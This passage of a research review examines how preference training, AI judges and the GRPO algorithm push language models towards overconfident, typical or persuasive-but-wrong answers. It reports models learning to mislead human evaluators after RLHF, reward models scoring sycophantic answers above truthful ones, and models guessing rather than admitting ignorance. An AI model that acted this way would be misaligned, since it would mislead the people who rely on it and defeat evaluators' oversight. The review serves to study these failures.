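| Wrong when strongly worded, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong when strongly worded, Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

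Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer. For strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, this risk is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, but people took hedges less seriously in that language, so the extra hedging protected them less than its frequency might suggest.

Whether people relied on the models too much depends on the model. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on such wording 66% of the time, which isn't obviously too much. But Llama-3.1-8B's strongly worded Japanese answers were right only 30% of the time, and a reader who goes by wording alone can't tell the two models apart.

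### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The evidence so far covers judges' reactions to answers that researchers had prepared or selected. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on approval affects human judges. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each story answer, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

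For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general human preferences and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
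|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how persuasive the wrong answers were. Evaluators did not become lazier, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

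On story questions, the trained models invented more plausible quotations and statistics and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. On programming tasks, they wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. So the experiment is about persuasive errors in general, and confident wording may have played only a small part.

The experiment also had serious flaws. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were not given the story. Without the information needed to produce or reward correct answers, training could only make the answers more plausible. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter,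 always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for story questions with the general reward model, but used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not retest the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluation.

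Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. But the human judges in their study had the story, though only three minutes to consult it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

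The human results still show that a model trained under a judge who cannot check its answers can learn to fool people who have some means of checking. They no longer support the stronger claim that standard RLHF does this when the judge and the model both have the information they need. In the rerun, the model could raise its reward more easily by being accurate.

### How current models differ

Recent models vary greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". In November 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

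This rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on six of the other ten. Its rate is 60%, and it gives six wrong answers. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of only 20% but gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't account for how confidently the model words a guess.

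Models also differ in how confident they say they are. In a small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but only 67% confident on average. DeepSeek V4 was 88% confident but right only 23% of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing. The study used only three texts, all chosen because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, so it can't establish how well calibrated these models are in general, but one recent model, Claude Fable 5, was clearly underconfident on this task.

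These differences show that current training methods don't inevitably produce overconfidence, but they don't show which training step causes it. Gemini 4 Argon may guess less because its developers used a reward model that didn't penalise expressions of doubt, because they fine-tuned it on examples of admitting ignorance, or because they penalised wrong answers more heavily than missing ones. Training can also produce overconfidence even when raters and reward models don't favour confident wording. Tests of finished models can't separate these explanations, so a developer would have to measure the same model's guessing rate before and after each step.

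## Whether judges favour unusual claims or familiar ones

A judge gives a model reason to choose an unusual explanation over a familiar one only if the judge values surprise for its own sake. A dislike of hedging is not enough. Researchers have looked for a preference for surprise mainly in evaluations of research ideas, because judges often score those for novelty.

### Research ideas that look better on paper

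*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) compared an AI judge's scores for research ideas with what scientists went on to publish. A language model proposed 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half, it first read papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the name of the topic. A different model, Qwen3-32B, then scored every idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality. Jiang searched 27,589 papers published in the 30 months from June 2023 for close matches, then calculated each idea's actual impact from the citations and venue of its best match. Ideas with no match had an impact of zero.

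The judge gave the two sets of ideas almost the same overall score (7.44 and 7.40), although 81% of the ideas that drew on earlier papers matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the ideas written without any reading. The judge rated the ideas written without reading as more novel and more likely to have an impact. Among the ideas that drew on earlier papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have less actual impact (rank correlation −0.29). The correlation among the other ideas was −0.14, which could be chance.

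Jiang describes the ideas that the judge scored highly but that matched no paper as "grand but vague". One, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several AI agents, scored 8 out of 10. A narrower proposal for improving image generators scored 7.33, below the median, but closely resembled a paper that later received 53 citations.

These results don't prove that the judge mistook empty ideas for original ones. An idea gets credit only if someone published something similar within 30 months, which is less likely for more original ideas. Even a perfect judge could therefore produce a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it, because the measure is meant to capture how well ideas anticipate real research. The judge model also dates from 2025, so its training data may have included some of the later papers, leading it to mark down ideas that were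 new in 2023 but familiar by then. The correlation of −0.29 is also modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in ranks.

A more direct test is to carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling them which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results on nearly the same form earlier reviewers had used for the proposals.

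| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects those leads could be due to chance. The study does show that human experts had overrated the AI proposals. Even the novelty scores fell, although the methods had not changed. Reviewers of a finished project have more information, so they may have recognised familiar elements that the proposal obscured, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

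Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing that claims can seem insightful even when they are stronger than the evidence supports. But nobody trained the AI system on reviewers' scores, so its proposals show only what such training might amplify.

### AI hypotheses and the scientists' own

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the questions behind recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. More than 5,000 of the papers' authors rated AI hypotheses about their own work from 1 to 9. The researchers also had AI judges rate the AI hypotheses alongside the scientists' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

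The judges may have been right, since the scientists did not rate their own hypotheses for comparison. But the judges' ratings of the AI hypotheses predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. Across several ways of prompting the judges, the correlation never exceeded 0.35 for novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true.

Bao and colleagues estimated how each rating affected a scientist's willingness to pursue a hypothesis. Novelty had a weight of 0.12, about the same as feasibility, while the probability of being true had a weight of 0.31. At equal probability, the scientists preferred the more novel hypothesis, but they would not accept a much lower probability for the sake of novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel.

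The models scored high on novelty without necessarily contradicting anyone. The closest thing to a contrarian claim in this study is a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. Scientists proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. It is unclear whether training on approval causes this, because models trained only to predict text did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. The models may propose so few because scientists rarely publish null results, so the training data contains few examples.

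### Why surprise can pass for insight

The sociologist Murray Davis argued in a 1971 essay, *That's Interesting!*, that theorists become famous because audiences find their theories interesting, whether or not the theories are true. In his account, an interesting theory contradicts something its audience takes for granted, typically by holding that what seems to be one thing is really another. Audiences find a theory obvious if it confirms what they already assume, and absurd if it contradicts something they firmly believe.

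On this account, the toll theory would appeal most to a reader who has a vague idea that old harbours silt up. A historian who has spent years studying the port's sediment might dismiss it. The first reader would feel they were seeing the port's history in a new light whether the theory was true or false.

Claims can also seem original because they are hard to check. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, call this "the judge problem". A judge who reads only the final text can't tell whether anyone has compared a claim with earlier work. In their pilot, an AI judge compared research ideas that a model had revised in different ways. One method required the model to give a source or other reason for every change, while another let it revise the text without looking anything up. The judge repeatedly treated citations as a sign that the idea was unoriginal, and gave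 higher marks for novelty to the bolder, unchecked version. The pilot covered only three ideas, and the unchecked method also generated more than twice as much text, so the result illustrates the problem more than it tests for it.

Li and Chen's larger study partly contradicts the idea that untested claims look more original. They took early versions of 26 real research ideas and paired two revisions of each. One was the version the researchers went on to carry out, summarised without its results. The other was a rewrite by a language model that had done no reading and run no experiments. An AI judge without access to the literature preferred the researchers' version on novelty in 19 pairs and the rewrite in three. It preferred the rewrite on feasibility in 16 pairs and the researchers' version in eight, though that difference could be due to chance.

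When the judge could search for earlier work on each claim, the researchers' lead over the rewrites on novelty shrank to 13 pairs against nine. The real ideas made specific claims in a crowded field, so a search usually found something similar. Several of the rewrites made claims so general that the search found no match, and the judge accepted them. The shift was small enough to be chance, but the judge's written explanations show how it happened. In the earlier arithmetic, vagueness lowers the share of errors that a judge catches. A literature search may widen the gap between vague and specific claims by making the judge stricter only with the specific ones. Li and Chen propose that a judge should count a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing to compare it with.

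Some current evaluations score two kinds of novelty separately. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge 11 systems that propose research ideas. For "conceptual novelty", the judges looked for an inspiring new perspective without consulting the literature, so an idea could score well even if its mechanism was already known. For "literature novelty", they compared the mechanism with published work.

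The study also tested whether the systems could anticipate later papers from earlier literature, which is close to Jiang's measure. The researchers' own system came first on both that test and conceptual novelty, so a system can do well on both. But SciAgents, which came second at anticipating papers, came last for conceptual novelty when GPT-6 Astra wrote the ideas. The comparison is loose because different models generated the ideas for the two tests.

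### Judges who find everything fairly novel

AI judges mostly don't give extreme ideas extreme scores, which would limit how much reward a model could get for being original. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a test built from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each idea has a novelty score from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' ratings. The seven models tested mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any of the ideas that deserved a 1.

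GPT-5, the best of the seven by the study's main measure, was off by 0.93 points on average. Answering 3 every time would have given a smaller average error, 0.86 points, because of the mix of scores in the test set.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Think-Probe-Respond*, a follow-up by Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), tested six more models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and only Gemini 3 Pro occasionally got the extreme scores right. The models' written reasons often resembled those of the human reviewers, which suggests that the models had information about novelty that their scores didn't reflect. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read a novelty score from a model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. Across nine open models, the classifier scored 22% better on average than the best alternative method, but it was still far from accurate.

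In the study by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated weak hypotheses harshly, while AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the AI judges to use extreme scores barely spread out their ratings. A judge that avoids both ends of the scale gives little extra credit for a breakthrough and doesn't penalise a reworded old idea, so a model could earn decent marks for novelty without risking an unusual claim.

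Other work shows no clear direction either. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of how to detect biases in AI judges automatically, defines both a "novelty bias" towards innovative solutions and a "familiarity bias" towards well-known techniques. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

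### Raters' preference for typical text

Most preference training never asks about novelty. Raters choose the answer they find better or more helpful, and here there is good evidence that they lean towards the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

R(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y | x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and π_base is the probability that a model trained only to predict text would write it. If α is positive, raters favour typical answers over equally useful unusual ones.

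To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more predictable answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to calculate the probabilities. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and find text truer when it is easy to process.

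With this reward, the formula for the ideal trained policy in the first section becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · e^(β · r_true(x, y))

The exponent is greater than one, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer, even when both are equally good. Suppose the model gives the toll as the cause in 10% of its answers and the silt in 90%, and raters find both answers equally useful. Training cuts the toll's share to 3.6% if αβ is 0.5, and to 1.2% if αβ is 1.

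Judges' preference for surprising claims would have to outweigh this. To keep its 10% share, the toll answer would need to score α · ln 9, or about 2.2α, higher on the rest of the reward. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the one-point advantage that raised the bold answer's share to 23% in the first section would leave it at about 9%.

These shares only illustrate the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per word fragment, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates can't be used in it directly. More importantly, the probability of a text depends on its wording as well as the opinion it expresses. "Everything you know about the port is wrong" is a familiar sort of sentence, and may be easier for a model to predict than a careful account of sediment. Typicality bias therefore works against unusual text, whether or not its claims are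 unusual.

AI judges also favour predictable text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why AI judges prefer answers from models in their own family. The judges assigned the typical word fragment in those answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% in answers from other families. Allowing for predictability reduced the preference for the judge's own family by 61%. Predictability may not be the cause, since something else could make an answer both easier to predict and better.

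Judges often have good reason to distrust improbable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that when developers make a model's word choices more random, its writing becomes less coherent but hardly more novel. The paper also finds that training after the text-prediction stage makes a model's own writing more predictable, but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it judges. This makes it less likely that models trained by AI judges would become increasingly conventional judges themselves.

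### How alike the answers become

If training favours typical answers, trained models should repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars and got the same joke each time. When they asked for several answers with a probability for each, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and factual accuracy did not fall. Training had apparently made unusual answers rare without removing them.

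*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu that traced the loss of variety to DPO, a form of preference training. Fine-tuning on examples preserved variety. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This is not a fault when the shared answer is correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that the loss of variety is not inevitable with fine-tuning on examples, which can also leave a model's answers more varied than the examples it learned from.

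Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models open-ended questions 50 times each and measured how similar the answers were. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 on their scale. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

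Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question are bound to be similar. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither study collected answers from people, which might also be similar. Newer models may be improving. Bao and colleagues found that models without step-by-step reasoning proposed similar hypotheses, while reasoning models proposed hypotheses as diverse as the scientists' own.

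A model can be repetitive without being conventional. If it blamed the toll every time, for example, it would be both repetitive and contrarian. But these studies make it unlikely that ordinary preference training spreads out a model's answers the way a prize contest spreads out forecasts, or the way a bonus for diversity might.

### Agreement with the judge

Judges' own opinions affect their choices, as does their taste in text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and that a preference model scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones. These findings fit the results of Shapira and colleagues on users' mistakes.

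Sycophancy usually works against contrarian claims, because most people hold common opinions. Suppose 80% of raters already believe that silt ruined the port, 20% blame the toll, and each gives an extra point to an answer that matches their view. If the model can't tell who is asking, blaming the silt earns 0.8 extra points on average and blaming the toll earns 0.2. If users reveal their opinions in the prompt, the model can earn the full point every time by agreeing with them. It will then make contrarian claims only to users who already believe them.

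Many raters will have no opinion about a medieval port, so a sycophantic model has no opinion of theirs to agree with. Their ratings then depend more on how familiar, confident or interesting the answer sounds.

Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer or pair of answers, and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. This suggests that their scores are less reliable for an unusual claim that some raters love and others dislike, but it doesn't show whether they err for or against the claim.

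### A hypothesis that fits most of the results

Judges may reward claims that are framed as new but not claims that contradict their own beliefs. A model could then gain by presenting a fairly conventional view as a discovery or by coining a grand name for something vague, but lose by plainly saying that the judge is wrong. No study here has tested this hypothesis directly.

Judges may favour claims that sound ambitious but don't contradict what they already believe. This is consistent with the ideas that impressed Jiang's judge but matched no later paper, because they sounded ambitious and contradicted nobody. The high novelty scores that AI judges gave to hypotheses from models that almost never predicted the absence of an expected effect also fit this explanation. So do the scientists' preference for hypotheses like their own and people's preference for answers that match their beliefs,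 though these only show an aversion to disagreement. Davis similarly thought that audiences enjoy losing an assumption they hold loosely but reject an attack on a firm belief.

Other results fit less well. In the study of 26 pairs, the judge without access to the literature rated the ideas that researchers had actually pursued as much more novel than unchecked rewrites. AI judges also gave fewer top marks on RINoBench than one would expect if framing easily swayed their scores.

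Another, simpler explanation for the conflicting evidence is that the studies asked judges different questions. A judge may score an idea highly for novelty and still prefer a safer one. Most of the evidence that judges favour unusual claims comes from novelty scores, while most of the evidence that they favour familiar ones comes from overall preferences. If this fully explains the conflict, ordinary preference training would favour familiar claims, and only developers who include a novelty score in the reward would need to worry about grand, vague ones.

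An experiment could separate the two explanations by recording what each judge believes about a question, then showing them four answers that are equally likely to be true. Two would agree with the judge and two would disagree, and each pair would have one answer framed as a discovery and one stated plainly. If the hypothesis is right, judges asked only which answer is better would choose the one framed as a discovery when it agrees with them, but the framing would not make them choose an answer that contradicts a firm belief.

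## Overconfidence produced by the training algorithm itself

A model can become overconfident even when no judge reads its answers and its reward depends only on actual outcomes, so overconfidence after training does not prove that a judge rewarded confident wording. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict chance events and rewarded them with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability should earn the most reward on average. One widely used algorithm still produced extremely overconfident models because of a single division in its formula.

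### One division in the formula

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and answer i earns a reward r_i. GRPO then calculates the answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

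Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 90%, and the reward is minus the Brier score.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Advantage of saying 90%, without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
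| Advantage of saying 90%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Every prediction in the group is scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, the bold prediction and the more cautious one both do well, and their rewards are close together. If it doesn't, the bold prediction does much worse, but the spread of rewards is also four times as large, and GRPO divides by that spread. After this division, the bold prediction gains as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong, and it is right more often.

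Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out where this leads for events with any number of outcomes. When groups are large, training no longer aims for the true probability q(k) of each outcome k, but for a probability proportional to

q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where σ_k is the spread of rewards when outcome k occurs. In the example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is 1.875, so training aims for a prediction of about 90%.

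The target also moves as the model changes. If the model's predictions for a yes-or-no event all lie close together, the target odds are approximately the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. The division therefore pushes a model that correctly predicts 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, towards odds of 49 to 9, which is 84%. Once the model predicts 84%, the target becomes 93%, and so on up to the highest probability the model can give. Only an event with a 50% chance creates no such push.

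Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't cause comparable overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec show that without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is the true one multiplied by a constant slightly below 1, so training still favours the same prediction. PPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) don't use this division. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group.

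### Results with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen chance of "yes". They trained a minimal model to assign each category a probability of "yes" from 1% to 99%. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which is another proper scoring rule. After training with GRPO, the model assigned 99% to categories where the chance of "yes" was above 50% and 1% to those where it was below.

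They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from real biology experiments to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. In the table, AUC measures how well the predictions separate "yes" cases from "no" cases.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUC, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUC, gene experiments |
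|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The first ECE matches what such extreme answers would produce. Events with chances spread evenly between 50% and 100% happen 75% of the time on average, so a model that predicts 99% for all of them is 24 percentage points too high. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so it was almost the same for all four algorithms, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

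The gene experiments probably overstate the harm a careful developer would see. GRPO's score on validation data started falling early in training, but the researchers tested all four models at the point that was best for the other three because they wanted to know what GRPO's predictions would converge to.

Ye and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. They used a Brier score that sums the errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. With a logarithmic reward, the model scored 0.779 when trained with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. The two trained models picked the right outcome about equally often. Ye and colleagues point out that when an event has more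 than two outcomes, the division can instead flatten a forecast or shift it towards the wrong outcome, but in their runs it made forecasts too extreme.

This division can't explain the confidence that Leng and colleagues measured after preference training, because they used PPO. But if a model trained with GRPO is overconfident, researchers need to rule out the division as the cause before attributing the overconfidence to the judge.

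### Rewards for right answers

Training on mathematics and code usually doesn't require the model to state a probability. The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a reward of 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that such a reward does not depend on how confident the model is.

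Reinforcement learning can still make a model's internal probabilities too extreme, with or without GRPO's division. As a model graded against an answer key learns to blame the silt every time, the probability it gives to that answer approaches 100%, though the answer is right only 70% of the time. If the model is instead fine-tuned on examples, 70% of which blame the silt, it learns to give that answer a probability of 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes the poor calibration of models trained by reinforcement learning to this difference.

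*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that right-or-wrong rewards also encourage guessing. A model that says "I don't know" gets no reward, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1. This may be why some current models guess so often, even if no rater dislikes expressions of doubt.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more formal account in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The average reward on a question equals the total probability the model gives to correct responses, so a model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. They argue that it will then be just as certain about similar questions that it gets wrong. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, however, so they go too far in claiming to prove that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response.

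When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the average probability the model gave its own responses on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained a smaller mathematics model and found that it gave both right and wrong responses probabilities near 100%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute overconfidence to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a probability. They argue that clipping stops training from further lowering the probability of bad responses while the probability of good ones keeps rising. Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping limit in their artificial task and found almost no effect on calibration, but they rewarded the model for reporting honest probabilities. Neither result establishes how much clipping matters when the reward depends only on whether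 an answer is right.

The division has a smaller effect here. It triples every advantage in the group when seven of eight answers are right, and doubles them when four are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias towards very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Both are highest when p is 1, so dropping the division changes how much each question counts, but training still rewards certainty.

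### Internal probabilities and stated confidence

A model's internal probabilities and its stated confidence can change in opposite directions. Fan and colleagues explain that internal probabilities measure how likely the model was to write a particular text, not how likely the text is to be correct. A model that is sure of an answer but could word it in ten ways may give each wording a low probability.

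Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence before and after GRPO. They report ECE and positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Both errors are averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | PCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probabilities | 49.0% to 60.4% | 0.311 to 0.248 | 0.312 to 0.362 |
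| Stated number | 46.4% to 57.4% | 0.435 to 0.372 | 0.426 to 0.363 |

PCE exceeds ECE here, which is impossible under the paper's definition, so the calculation presumably averages over only the overconfident bins. If so, the internal probabilities became more overconfident in those bins, even though overall calibration improved. Stated confidence became less overconfident on both measures. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%, while its accuracy rose by 11 points. These figures only partly support the paper's claim that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes calibration worse.

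Xie and colleagues' results are also milder than their abstract, where they write that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". They trained a small model separately in three ways on the same data and measured its confidence from the probabilities of its answer labels, or of "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO, 0.117 with DPO and 0.034 with fine-tuning on examples. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement with GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well after GRPO as before, slightly worse after DPO, and clearly better after fine-tuning. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment can't show how much overconfidence that first round caused.

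A model's stated confidence can be too high before this kind of training begins. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three publicly available models for a confidence score with each answer. Fewer than 5% of the scores were below 50%, and the models gave high scores to wrong answers too.

Reinforcement learning changes this habit slowly because a model learns only from the confidence values it outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a given confidence value in proportion to how often the model already outputs it. Even after training with a reward for calibration, one model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

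The model may have better information than its stated confidence reflects. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines a model's internal activations at the point where it states its confidence. It concludes that the relevant signal exists before calibration training, which mainly changes how the model converts that signal into a number.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

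Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward puts the two goals in conflict. If a model is overconfident, and more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, updates that improve its accuracy also raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), splits each response in two. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence score. The reasoning and answer earn the usual right-or-wrong reward. The confidence score c earns

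−|c − (λ · group accuracy + (1 − λ) · own correctness)|

where group accuracy is the share of the group's answers that were right, own correctness is 1 or 0, and λ sets the balance between them. Each reward affects only the words or numbers it was meant for. Group accuracy makes the target steadier, since a single answer is simply right or wrong.

Averaged over the same five sets of problems, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. Splitting the rewards evidently helped, but the formula still gives the model an incentive to exaggerate its confidence, because absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. For example, if 70% of a group's answers are right, λ is 0.5 and the model can't tell which answers are right, its expected reward is highest when it reports 85% confidence.

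### Which methods keep the division

DCPO keeps GRPO's division for both rewards, as does the method of Fan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe this division as part of the usual way to train confidence. It probably does less harm in confidence training than in forecasting. When a model rates its own answers, a group normally contains both right and wrong ones, and the same divisor applies to all of them. In forecasting, the whole group is right or wrong together, so the divisor depends on the outcome.

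Forecasting researchers have largely dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues leave it out, as do two earlier forecasting methods they cite, by Turtel and colleagues and by Chandak and colleagues. Dr. GRPO, a general-purpose variant from 2025, also removes it, along with a feature that reduced the penalty for long wrong answers. These are all research methods, so they don't show which version developers use for commercial models.

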